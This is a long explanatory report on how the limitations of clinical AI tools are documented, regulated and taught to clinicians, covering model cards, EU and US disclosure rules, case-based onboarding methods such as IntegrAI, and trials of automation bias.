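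People could have worked out what to do from the figure, but evidently they didn't. For a fake-review detector, an explicit instruction would have been "choose the opposite of the AI's answer." For woodpeckers, saying that the AI confuses two named species comes close to an instruction, because the user then knows what the other answer is. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not test different wordings against each other and the tasks differ in other ways. They list descriptions that propose an alternative answer as something to try next.

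Advising clinicians to reverse the tool's answer will seldom be right in medicine. Reversal works only where a yes-or-no tool is wrong more than half the time, and a tool that is wrong that often on an important subgroup probably shouldn't give an answer there at all. The usual advice will be to look again or ask for another test.

The experiment was also easier for its participants than clinical work would be, because the description appeared on exactly the right items and nobody had to remember it or recognise when it applied. Real software can do this for features it can detect, such as the length of a review. It can't do this for woodpeckers, because it has no access to a bird's true species. It could display the description whenever its own answer is one of the two species, but that would miss a woodpecker it had classified as something else. To warn about crushed tissue, it would need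 a detector for crushing, which would make errors of its own.

Results from online workers paid $2 for 15 minutes are also weak evidence of how doctors would behave. Specialists may notice more failures without help, as people did with the satellite images, and Cabrera and colleagues expect that people may act more cautiously when mistakes have serious consequences.

### Model cards and fact labels

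Most written limitations reach hospitals in a longer document about the whole model. One such document is the model card, which Google researchers proposed in 2019 as a one- or two-page record of a model's training data, intended uses and performance. It was meant mainly to help developers communicate with each other, and it covers any kind of model. The template has sections for performance broken down by relevant groups and conditions, and for uses the developers consider out of scope.

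The Model Facts label for clinicians followed in 2020. Its designers borrowed from drug fact boxes, which summarise a medicine's benefits and risks in plain terms. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* explains that the first label described Sepsis Watch, a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. The label had separate sections for directions and warnings. One warning was not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because the developers had not trained or tested it there.

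That is a good warning by Cabrera and colleagues' criteria, since every clinician knows whether a patient is in intensive care. It also concerns an unsuitable use, which is the easiest kind of limitation to write down because the developers know, without running any tests, which patients they left out of the data.

Clinicians do use models outside their intended purpose. Mingels and colleagues describe INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have finished curative treatment. A study used it for decisions about the first treatment instead, and its recommendations were inadequate. Stating plainly that the tool is only for patients who have completed treatment could prevent that mistake.

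The Coalition for Health AI, an American group of health systems and technology companies, later produced a model card for health tools. It resembles the Model Facts label but has separate fields for known risks and limitations and for known biases. US regulators listed 31 facts, called "source attributes", that the makers of certain health software had to disclose about each predictive tool. The table shows how the four formats handle limitations.

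| Format | Subgroups | Unsuitable uses | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card (2019) | Results broken down by groups and conditions the developer chooses | Out-of-scope uses | Free text under caveats |
| Model Facts label (2020) | Results for different test populations | Target population, with examples of inappropriate use | Free text under warnings |
| Coalition for Health AI's card | Results on fairness between groups | Settings and uses to avoid | A field for risks and limitations and another for biases |
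| 31 source attributes | Results of fairness testing | Out-of-scope uses | Known risks and limitations |

All four formats leave the wording of a known failure to the developer. None has a separate field for the direction of an error, or for how a user would recognise an affected case. A developer could enter "performance may be reduced on images of poor quality" in any of them. Some of the Dutch participants in Mingels and colleagues' interviews complained that developers fill in the limitations too vaguely.

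The fairness fields also have a gap, because they prompt developers to compare patients by sex, age or ethnicity. Those comparisons matter, but many of the weak subgroups found so far depend on something else, such as a chest drain, a small lesion or crushed tissue. A developer could complete the fairness section conscientiously without checking any of these. The original model card is more flexible, since it also covers the instruments used to collect the data and the conditions in which they were used.

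### Whether anybody reads them

Documentation of a tool's limitations can be incomplete, and clinicians may ignore it even when it is complete. Mingels and colleagues reviewed earlier research and conclude that AI developers generally follow reporting standards poorly, and that reports that do follow them are often too technical to help clinicians judge a model's risks or intended use.

The best-known claim about readership is that clinicians rarely opened these model cards during care. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), this was one reason the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which oversees the certification of electronic health records, decided in October 2026 to stop requiring the 31 attributes in the cards.

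Most clinical users probably did not engage with the information, but the evidence is second-hand. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that ONC relied on developers' reports for this claim. Developers can see how often users open a page, but they also bore the cost of writing the information, which may have given them a reason to report that it went unused.

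The way the information was delivered would also have discouraged readers. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rule let software companies show it on the screen, put it behind a further click, or link to it. A doctor with a patient waiting has little reason to follow a link to 31 facts, most of which, like the tool's source of funding, won't change the decision. Low readership is therefore a good argument against putting everything in one document and expecting doctors to consult it for each case, but a much weaker argument against telling them the two or three facts that would change what they do.

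Commenters on the proposal also replied that the main readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, not doctors at the bedside. These teams decide whether to buy a tool and later compare its performance with what the vendor promised. They can use a long document and need most of what is in it, including how the developer tested the tool and will maintain it.

Both sides can be right. A committee can reject a tool that performs badly on portable X-rays, but it isn't present when a doctor looks at one. Hospitals need the full document for the committee and a much shorter text for clinicians. The formats in the table mostly suit the committee.

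### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include most diagnostic software that counts as a medical device. Article 13 requires the provider (normally the developer) to give instructions for use to the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. In a hospital, the deployer is normally the hospital.

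The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create health risks. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for the specific groups the system is meant to be used on. A known weakness on rotated patients would belong in the instructions. The article requires the information to be clear and comprehensible to deployers, but doesn't require specific wording.

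Article 14 requires the provider to design and supply the system so that the people who oversee it can properly understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override its output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The law therefore reaches the clinician partly through the hospital, which receives the instructions and has to make sure that the right people understand them.

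None of this applies to medical devices yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported at the end of July that the changes were in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three of these articles. The date for AI embedded in regulated products, including medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including software for triaging emergency patients, the date is 2 December 2027.

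Even before then, the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to tell users about remaining risks, in the form of limitations, contraindications, precautions or warnings. But it covers all kinds of devices and contains much less than the AI Act about accuracy in particular groups.

### What American law requires

In the United States, the rules depend on whether a tool counts as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images generally does, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. The FDA requires labelling for prescription devices to give practitioners the relevant hazards, contraindications and precautions. In January 2025, the agency recommended in draft guidance that labelling for AI-enabled devices also explain how the AI works within the device, how well it performs and its known limitations. It suggested a model card as one way to present this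 information. FDA guidance is not binding, so developers may choose another approach that satisfies the law.

Many predictive tools inside electronic health records, such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores, fall outside the FDA's device review. For these, the main duty to disclose limitations came from HTI-1, a rule the US health department (HHS) finalised in December 2023. It applied to ONC-certified software, which according to HHS (2023) supports care in more than 96% of US hospitals. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

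From January 2025, makers of certified software had to provide, in plain language, the 31 attributes for the predictive tools they supplied. These had to include known risks and inappropriate uses, but Healthcare Dive noted that developers had to give access only to "a limited set of identified users". The rule also required developers to manage each tool's risks. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes this as a structured process for finding and reducing potential harms, covering validity, reliability, fairness and safety, among other things.

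That second requirement supported the first, because a duty to disclose known limitations does little if developers have no duty to look for them. A company that has never tested its tool on a subgroup can truthfully report no known weakness there.

The HTI-5 rule, which ONC proposed in December 2025, would have removed 34 of the 60 requirements for certified software and revised seven more. One of those revisions would have "fully remove[d]" the model card requirements, in ONC's words. ONC received more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements for decision-support tools as they were. The California Attorney General (2026) also wrote to ONC about the proposal and compared the model cards to a nutrition label.

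ONC dropped many of its proposed changes in the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, and removed only 14 requirements, but it went ahead with its proposal on model cards. From 28 December 2026, the rule removes both the 31 attributes and the duty to manage risks. Besides low readership, ONC cited the cost of compliance and argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. Of these, only the rules against discrimination cover the many tools that the FDA doesn't review, and they don't address a weakness such as poor performance on patients with an unusual blood test.

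The change could be temporary. ONC has said it may return to overseeing AI in later rules, possibly the next one, HTI-6, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Developers may also keep publishing model cards voluntarily, since they have already written them and some customers will ask for them.

### Getting the information to the clinician

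After 28 December, an American hospital that wants the 31 attributes for a tool outside the FDA's remit will have to get them through its contract with the vendor. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require them in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. Large hospitals can probably insist on this, but a small one may lack both the bargaining power and anyone to read the attributes. Hospitals and clinicians objected to the rule partly because it moves the work of vetting AI onto them.

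A contract could also require the vendor to give details that HTI-1 never required: which cases each known weakness affects, how a clinician would recognise them, whether the tool tends to miss disease or overcall it, and how many test cases the claim is based on. Hospital staff would then have what they need to write an instruction, except for the best alternative, which depends on local matters such as how quickly a patient can have a CT.

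Someone at the hospital also has to choose which limitations reach clinicians. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people other than developers could write behaviour descriptions, and that users could report failures and others could vote to confirm them. Clinicians would be well placed to do this because they know which weaknesses they can recognise and which they would catch anyway. Their reports would still need to be checked against the reference standard.

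Descriptions need a date and a version number as well. Cabrera and colleagues suggest giving users new descriptions whenever the AI model changes, so that they don't rely on an outdated mental model of it. A hospital that has copied the old description onto a poster or into its training slides has to replace it there too.

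## Teaching limitations through selected cases

A doctor can learn from a written limitation that an X-ray tool does badly when the patient lies rotated, but still has to judge whether a particular patient is rotated enough for the warning to apply. That threshold is hard to describe in words and much easier to show with two X-rays side by side, one of a patient rotated just enough to matter and one of a patient rotated slightly less.

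Practice cases may also be easier to remember when a doctor needs them. Research on learning suggests that people facing complicated decisions often recall similar experiences instead of applying a rule. A doctor who makes an error by following the tool in a practice case, and then sees the right answer, has an experience to recall that clinical work rarely provides so quickly.

Practice cases have to include the tool's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment that showed only correct AI suggestions in its first ten cases to make the system seem credible. A vendor's demonstration that shows only successes could have the same effect. Clinicians should also practice with the specific tool, because general teaching about AI is not enough. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study in which AI literacy training did not eliminate over-reliance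 on language models in diagnosis.

### A model of the learner

A practice case may teach one doctor something new but only confirm what another already does. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) therefore uses a simple mathematical model of the learner to work out which cases would help that learner most.

They assume that people start with a habit, such as deferring to the AI whenever they are unsure of their own answer. Each practice case teaches a lesson that replaces the habit, but only on new cases similar enough to that practice case. If several lessons apply, a vote among them decides, with lessons from more similar practice cases counting for more. If none applies, the person falls back on the habit. The person's skill at the task stays the same, since the teaching is about when to defer.

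In symbols, z is a new case, zᵢ is practice case i, and K(z, zᵢ) is a number for how similar they are. The lessons that apply to the new case are

B(z) = {i : K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ}

The number γᵢ is the minimum similarity to case i that another case must have for the lesson from case i to apply. Mozannar and colleagues call it a radius, although a higher γᵢ gives a smaller region. The similarity can be computed from embeddings, the lists of numbers that slice discovery methods also use.

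The lesson attached to each practice case is the better of two choices:

rᵢ = 1 (follow the AI) if the person's expected loss on case i is at least as large as the AI's, and rᵢ = 0 (decide alone) otherwise.

Loss here can mean the chance of a wrong answer, so the right lesson may be to follow the AI on a kind of case it often gets wrong, if the person gets it wrong even more often.

### Choosing the cases

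The selection method is greedy, meaning it takes the best next step each time without planning ahead. Each possible lesson combines a candidate case with a radius. Starting with no practice cases, the method calculates how many errors the modelled learner would make after each lesson. It keeps the lesson that leaves the fewest errors, then repeats the search with that lesson already learned.

The radius matters as much as the case. If it is too narrow, the lesson applies to almost nothing, and if it is too wide, the lesson covers cases where the opposite choice is better. In the strict version of the method, a region can grow only while every case inside it has the same best choice. Suppose the clinician does better deciding alone on the ten X-rays most like a rotated practice case, but does better relying on the tool for the eleventh, where the patient is turned only slightly. The region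 then stops after the tenth, and the tenth and eleventh X-rays become contrasting examples that show the learner where the lesson ends.

In a small invented example of the selection, a tool is wrong on 25 of 100 X-rays. A doctor would read those 25 correctly without the tool, but always follows it and so makes 25 errors. There are four candidate practice cases. Half of the X-rays covered by the portable case are also covered by the rotated case, and the other half by the case with many tubes.

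| Candidate practice case | X-rays it covers | Errors prevented if taught first | Further errors prevented after the portable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable X-ray | 12 | 12 | – |
| Rotated patient | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Many tubes and wires | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Straight, clear X-ray | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy method picks the portable X-ray first, because it prevents 12 errors. Adding either the rotated patient or the tubes prevents four more, so two practice cases prevent 16 errors. Teaching the rotated patient and the tubes without the portable X-ray would have prevented 20. The straight X-ray is never worth teaching to this doctor, who already follows the tool there, though it might help a doctor who tends to ignore the tool.

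The greedy choice can therefore fall short of the best one, but Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how far. Let L(D) be the learner's total loss after studying the set of practice cases D. D_m is the greedy set of m cases, D* is the best possible set of that size, and ∅ means no practice cases at all. Then

L(D_m) ≤ (1 − 1/e) · L(D*) + (1/e) · L(∅)

where e is about 2.718. In words, the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reduction in loss that the best set would achieve. In the example, the best pair prevents 20 errors, so the greedy pair has to prevent at least 13. The proof depends on diminishing returns, because a lesson never prevents more errors when taught later than it would have earlier.

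The guarantee holds only for the strict version, and only if learners apply each lesson to exactly the cases within its radius. It covers only errors on the cases used for the selection, so it does not extend to new patients.

The strict version works poorly for real clinical tools. If a tool is right on half of all rotated X-rays, relying on it can be the best choice for one X-ray and the wrong choice for a nearly identical one, so the strict regions shrink to a handful of cases each. A looser setting keeps the regions usefully large by allowing some exceptions, but the proof no longer applies.

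Mozannar and colleagues gave simulated learners 30 practice cases and compared them with an ideal learner who always made the better choice. The simulated learners fell 6.4 percentage points short when the teaching method used full information about them, and 6.9 points short when it used a guess about how they used the tool. When it used a guess about where they made mistakes without the tool, the gap was 13.5 points, not much better than the 16.7 points without teaching. These simulations suggest that a hospital can probably get by with a rough idea of how its doctors use a tool, but needs to measure where they go wrong without it.

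Careful selection matters most when there is time for only a few cases. In a simulation with everyday images, four greedily chosen cases raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, while eight random cases raised it to 95.3%.

### Four steps for each case

The learner goes through four steps with each case the method has chosen. The learner first answers the case and decides whether to use the AI. The software then shows the correct answer, the AI's answer and which choice would have been better. Next, it shows the two contrasting examples and the features that the surrounding cases share. Finally, the learner writes a rule that describes this kind of case and what to do about it.

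Writing down a rule after a case makes clinicians think about what the case taught them and leaves them with notes in their own words. It also lets a teacher spot misunderstandings, such as when a doctor writes "the tool is bad at portable X-rays" after a case where the problem was that the patient was rotated.

### What crowd workers learned

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on online workers, 50 in each of three groups. The workers answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. The researchers had removed a sentence from each passage, which made some questions hard to answer and gave the workers a reason to use the AI.

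The simulated AI answered questions on 11 topics, such as politics and soccer, and was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. Workers who were taught practised on nine questions, each from a different topic, and then answered 15 more without feedback. They could hand a question to the AI but couldn't see its answer first, so they had to rely on what they had learned. The rules they had written stayed on the screen.

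The untaught group did not practise but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. A third group practised on cases chosen with LIME, an existing method that highlights the words that influenced a model's answer. That group saw no contrasting examples or description of the surrounding cases.

The scores are F1 scores, which measure how well an answer's words match the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI alone scored 46.7 because it answered seven of the 15 questions correctly.

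| Group | All questions | Questions they answered themselves | Questions they gave to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Untaught, but saw the AI's answers | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Taught with LIME | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| Taught, wrote accurate rules (25 people) | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Taught, wrote other rules (25 people) | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Overall, taught and untaught workers did equally well. This could mean that the teaching made up for not seeing the AI's answers, which often reveal an error to someone who has read the passage. It could also mean that neither the teaching nor the answers helped. A group that received neither would have shown which explanation was right.

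The LIME group is a fairer comparison, since it also practised and couldn't see the AI's answers during the test. It scored about five points lower than the main group, and 14 of its 50 members wrote accurate rules, compared with 25 of 50. This is the study's best evidence that the choice and presentation of cases matter, although their effects can't be separated.

Half of the taught workers failed to draw an accurate rule from the cases. Fourteen wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as the type of question instead of its topic, and eleven wrote something irrelevant. The half who wrote accurate rules scored significantly higher than the rest, by 9.3 points, but they may have been more careful readers, since most of their advantage came from questions they answered themselves.

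Even the people with accurate rules often didn't follow them. The AI was always right or always wrong on a topic, so anyone who gave it only the topics it was good at would have scored close to 100 on those questions, but these people scored 53.4. Forgetting can't explain this, because the rules were on the screen. One possible reason is that someone who can't find the answer in the passage loses nothing by handing over the question, even to an AI that is bad at the topic.

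### Writing the lessons automatically

Only half of the learners could work out the lesson for themselves, so the next version of the method stated it explicitly. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced this version, IntegrAI, which finds the regions and writes a description of each one.

IntegrAI first needs one set of answers that shows how well people perform without the AI and another that shows when they choose to use it. It uses these choices to estimate people's habits of using the AI, which the earlier method could only assume.

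It then searches the embeddings for a region N where changing the habit would prevent the most errors. The gain from a region is

gain(N) = Σᵢ∈N [loss on case i with the old habit − loss on case i with the new rule]

A region also can't be too small or too large, and the same choice has to be best for most of its cases. IntegrAI adds regions one at a time and discards any whose gain is too low to be worth a lesson.

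A language model then describes each region. It receives short captions of 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a sentence that tells the two groups apart. The software looks for counterexamples by finding the outside case that fits the sentence best and the inside case that fits it worst. It adds both to the model's input and asks for a new sentence.

For example, one region contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description left out that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when cars were present. The search then found a photograph of a busy city street at night, which was outside the region. After two more rounds, the description included that the highway was clear and uncongested.

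The lessons resemble the four steps of the earlier method, except that users read the rule instead of writing it. Users answer a case with the AI's help, find out who was right, and then see the description of the region, the recommended choice, and how accurate people and the AI are there. They can also browse other cases from the region. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

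Mozannar and colleagues tried IntegrAI on two non-medical tasks with online workers. In one, 50 people per group looked at blurred photographs of roads and said whether there was a traffic light. In the other, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer.

During the test, some groups also saw a message whenever a case fell in one of the regions, with the region's description and a recommendation on whether to use the AI. In the traffic-light study, another group received simpler lessons based on regions found by Domino, the slice discovery method described earlier.

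| Who decided | Traffic lights, % right | Exam questions, % right |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with AI and lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| People with AI and recommendations only | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with AI and Domino lessons | 80.4 | not tested |

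The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct answer per 20 photographs. The difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). People who had the lessons also decided slightly faster. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions.

It isn't clear what in the traffic-light lessons helped. The descriptions are very unlikely to be the reason, because most of them would fit almost any road. One, for example, described a region as city streets and highways with typical traffic and no severe weather. The practice itself, the feedback or the galleries of similar photographs may have helped instead. Mozannar and colleagues argue that familiarity with the task can't explain the gain, since the Domino lessons didn't produce a significant one. But the two kinds of lessons differed by only 2.2 points,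 a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

The exam descriptions were much clearer, naming regions such as psychology, US politics or anatomy. They may have failed to help because people already had most of that information. Everyone in both studies, including those without lessons, received a card listing the AI's accuracy on various kinds of cases. For the exam questions, the card listed 43% accuracy on machine learning and 85% on management and marketing. Anyone can recognise a marketing question, so the card was already a useful list of limitations.

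The traffic-light card was much less useful. It listed the AI's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none, but users were trying to find out whether there was a traffic light, so they couldn't tell which figure applied. Together, the two studies suggest that practice helps most when a list can't describe the cases where the AI is weak in a way users would recognise, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

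Mozannar and colleagues suggest other reasons for the exam result. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people alone, so people had little to gain by overruling it. The AI also sometimes wrote in its explanations that it couldn't answer, which warned users without any teaching.

Recommendations alone did not appear to have a consistent effect on accuracy. On the exam questions, accuracy fell by about five points and each question took six seconds longer. On traffic lights, people with recommendations alone scored about four points higher than people with neither recommendations nor training. Neither accuracy difference was significant after correction. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reported that recommendations made people do worse, and quoted Mozannar's view that people get confused and don't like being told what to do, but this describes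 only the exam questions.

### Predicting the AI's errors

Stringham and colleagues, whose tests of automatic failure descriptions appear earlier, suspected that people in the exam study might have learned where the AI fails but still answered badly because they didn't know the answers either. So they took the exam questions and descriptions from the IntegrAI study and measured how well people anticipated the AI's errors, rather than how well they answered.

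Their 20 participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but many gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. For each of 20 questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions through practice with feedback and went through the same 20 questions again.

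Eighteen of the 20 improved. The average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0009), with an effect size of 0.88. This effect size is the average difference divided by how much scores vary between people, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. People without a graduate background in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and those with one by 11.

The result is encouraging, but the study had no untaught group, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the teaching. Participants may have improved just by seeing the questions a second time. A large practice effect is unlikely because they received no feedback on the test questions, but they did have more time to think about them. They also knew the researchers personally and may have tried harder once they saw what the study was about.

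Much of the gain may also come from how the test was scored. The test included five questions that matched none of the descriptions, to check whether people would apply the lessons too widely. The correct response to these was "uncertain". Nobody gave it before the teaching, when participants had no descriptions to compare the questions with, but 63% of responses were correct afterwards. If those five questions counted the same as the other 15, they added about 16 points to the average score, which would be most of the gain. Improvement on these questions shows that people had learned which topics the lessons covered, not that they could predict the AI's errors.

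The results by subject are more informative.

| Subject | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People improved on ten subjects, nearly all of which the descriptions mentioned. They got worse on four subjects that the descriptions did not mention. Stringham and colleagues think that people applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. For example, participants learned that the AI does well on sociology and apparently assumed that moral scenarios were similar. They expected the AI to fail on 16 of the moral questions before the teaching and on only three afterwards, although the card in the IntegrAI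 study listed the AI's accuracy on moral scenarios as 44%.

This kind of mistake could be dangerous in a clinic. A doctor who learns that a tool is reliable on hip fractures might trust it on fractures of the pelvis, which appear on the same X-ray. The study didn't test whether contrasting examples help, but they ought to, since a sociology question next to a moral scenario would show where the lesson stops applying.

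### Why better predictions may not improve decisions

Users can anticipate more of an AI's errors without the user and AI together becoming more accurate. In an invented example, an AI answers 100 exam questions and gets 70 right. Users accept its answer unless they expect it to be wrong, and then they answer the question themselves.

| | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors the user expects (out of 30) | 10 | 20 |
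| Correct AI answers the user doubts (out of 70) | 5 | 10 |
| Correct predictions about the AI | 75 | 80 |
| Final answers right, if the user gets a third of the doubted questions right | 70 | 70 |
| Final answers right, if the user gets four fifths of them right | 77 | 84 |

In both cases, the user predicts the AI's errors better after the teaching. A user who can answer only a third of the questions on which they doubt the AI gains nothing, because the extra errors they catch are offset by the correct answers they reject. A user who can answer four fifths of those questions gains seven points. People in the exam study answered about half of all questions correctly without the AI, and presumably fewer of the hard ones, so better predictions may not have raised their scores much.

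Another reason is that people don't always act on what they know, as with the crowd workers who ignored their own accurate rules. People may also be bad at combining their own judgement with the AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, even though the two partly rest on the same information. Teaching radiologists where a tool is weak would not correct a habit of underrating it elsewhere.

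Team accuracy can also improve while error anticipation gets worse, as in the thousand-case clinic. Error anticipation is therefore most useful for finding out why teaching has failed. If it doesn't rise, people haven't understood the lessons or can't match them to cases. If it rises but team accuracy doesn't, they probably need a better alternative to the AI's answer. People taking an exam can only fall back on their own guess, whereas a doctor can ask a colleague or order a scan, so exam studies may understate how much the same knowledge helps in a hospital. Even so, a hospital deciding whether to pay for the training should judge it by the final decisions.

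### Similar cases for stroke therapists

The studies of selected cases so far used online workers or students. *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea with 16 therapists who had experience in stroke rehabilitation. The AI analyzed a video of a stroke survivor raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking. It assessed how far the patient could move and whether other parts of the body, such as the trunk, were making up for a weak arm.

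The therapists could explore a map of earlier patients, which by default highlighted the five most similar to the current one. For each of these they could see an image, the patient's condition, how the AI had done and how far therapists had agreed. A therapist might learn that the AI tended to be wrong on patients like the current one, or that therapists couldn't agree on them.

This is looser than the teaching methods above. The software picks cases because they resemble the current patient, regardless of what the therapist already knows. Nobody tests the therapists on those cases or asks them to write down a lesson. Anyone copying the design should make sure the AI's results come from cases kept out of its training.

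Each therapist worked with and without the examples, in random order. In each condition, they judged eight cases on their own and then again with the AI's output, which was wrong on four. In both conditions, the software also showed which measurements had most influenced the AI. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how well the therapists' judgements matched those of an expert therapist.

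| | Without examples: alone, then with AI | With examples: alone, then with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 81, then 78 | 86, then 84 |
| Cases the AI got right | 84, then 88 | 87, then 88 |
| Cases the AI got wrong | 79, then 68 | 86, then 79 |

Wrong outputs lowered the therapists' scores by 11 points without the examples and by 7 points with them. Lee and colleagues conclude that the examples reduced over-reliance. The therapists were also faster with the examples, averaging 45 seconds per assessment instead of 60.

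The evidence for less over-reliance is weak. The therapists did better in the condition with examples even before they saw the AI's output (86 against 81), so the two drops start from different levels. The paper tests each drop separately but does not test whether one was larger than the other. Therapists went along with a wrong output in 5.6% of decisions without examples and 4.9% with them, a gap that a single different decision in about 140 would produce. Some therapists also found the interactive parts confusing, so the software itself may have needed an introduction.

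Some researchers want to make training on a tool's errors routine for doctors. David Sontag, the senior researcher on IntegrAI, told MIT News that doctors who make treatment decisions with AI may first have to do this kind of training. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a similar proposal from breast imaging, in which radiologists would record their own impression before seeing the AI's, and teaching would be based on the cases where the two disagree. The record would show when a doctor changed a correct impression to match the AI's error. Disagreements alone would miss the cases where doctor and AI make the same mistake, so a teaching set should also include some of those, with advice on what other test to order.

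Mozannar told MIT News that the method's biggest limitation is the amount of data available. To find the traffic-light regions, the researchers collected answers from 25 people on 400 photographs and used a statistical model to predict how people would have answered the rest. In a clinical equivalent, specialists would read several hundred cases with and without the tool before anyone wrote a lesson. The developers would also have to recheck the practice cases after every software update.

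## Whether clinicians catch the errors they were warned about

Doctors who have learned where an AI tool fails still have to apply that knowledge when the tool gives a wrong answer. In several trials, researchers have given clinicians wrong AI advice to see how many would reject it. They call the tendency to accept such advice automation bias.

Hospitals can prepare clinicians for an AI tool's errors in three ways. General AI training teaches them how a class of tools works and how to check its output. A general warning tells them that a particular tool can be wrong, and perhaps how often. Specific instruction teaches them which cases that tool gets wrong, such as X-rays of rotated patients. Most of the evidence concerns clinicians who had no preparation or only general training.

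### Wrong advice without a warning

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the diagnoses were wrong. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing as well as experts and gave no warning about errors.

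Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% accepted both, so they rejected about half overall. The other doctors rejected about 38%. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at rejecting the wrong diagnoses, so a doctor's stated distrust of AI is a poor guide to whether that doctor will reject a wrong answer.

Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who accepted both errors "susceptible", but two cases are too few to tell susceptible doctors from unlucky ones. If every radiologist had an even chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both, which is close to what happened. Every X-ray also came with advice, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made without it.

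In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

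The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing that irrelevant features, such as low bone density, had influenced the model. Jabbour, one of the researchers, told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the heat maps, which was not a statistically significant improvement over showing the predictions alone.

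The model overcalls pneumonia in patients over 80, which would be easy to put in a one-sentence warning because clinicians know each patient's age. Clinicians who see a heat map that highlights bone have to work out that rule themselves. The trial compared heat maps with no heat maps, so it can't show whether such a warning would have worked.

The same figures show how an average can hide a harmful limitation. If a tool raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points on most patients and lowered it by 11.3 points on the rest, it would still improve accuracy overall as long as the rest made up fewer than one patient in five.

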